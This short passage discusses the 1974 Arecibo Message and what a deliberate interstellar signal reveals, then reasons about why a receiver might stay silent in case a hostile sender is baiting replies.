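A deliberate message gives away more. The Arecibo Message of 1974, which astronomers aimed at a star cluster thousands of light years away, briefly described Earth, humanity and the telescope that sent it. Anyone who detected such a signal would learn that a technological civilisation existed and which direction to look, even without decoding it.

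The receiver would also learn that the sender was willing to reveal itself. This could be mildly reassuring, since an attacker that already knew its target's location would lose the advantage of surprise by announcing itself. But a hostile civilisation that didn't know where others lived might transmit to bait them into answering. The receiver would have a reason to stay silent even if it thought the sender was probably friendly.
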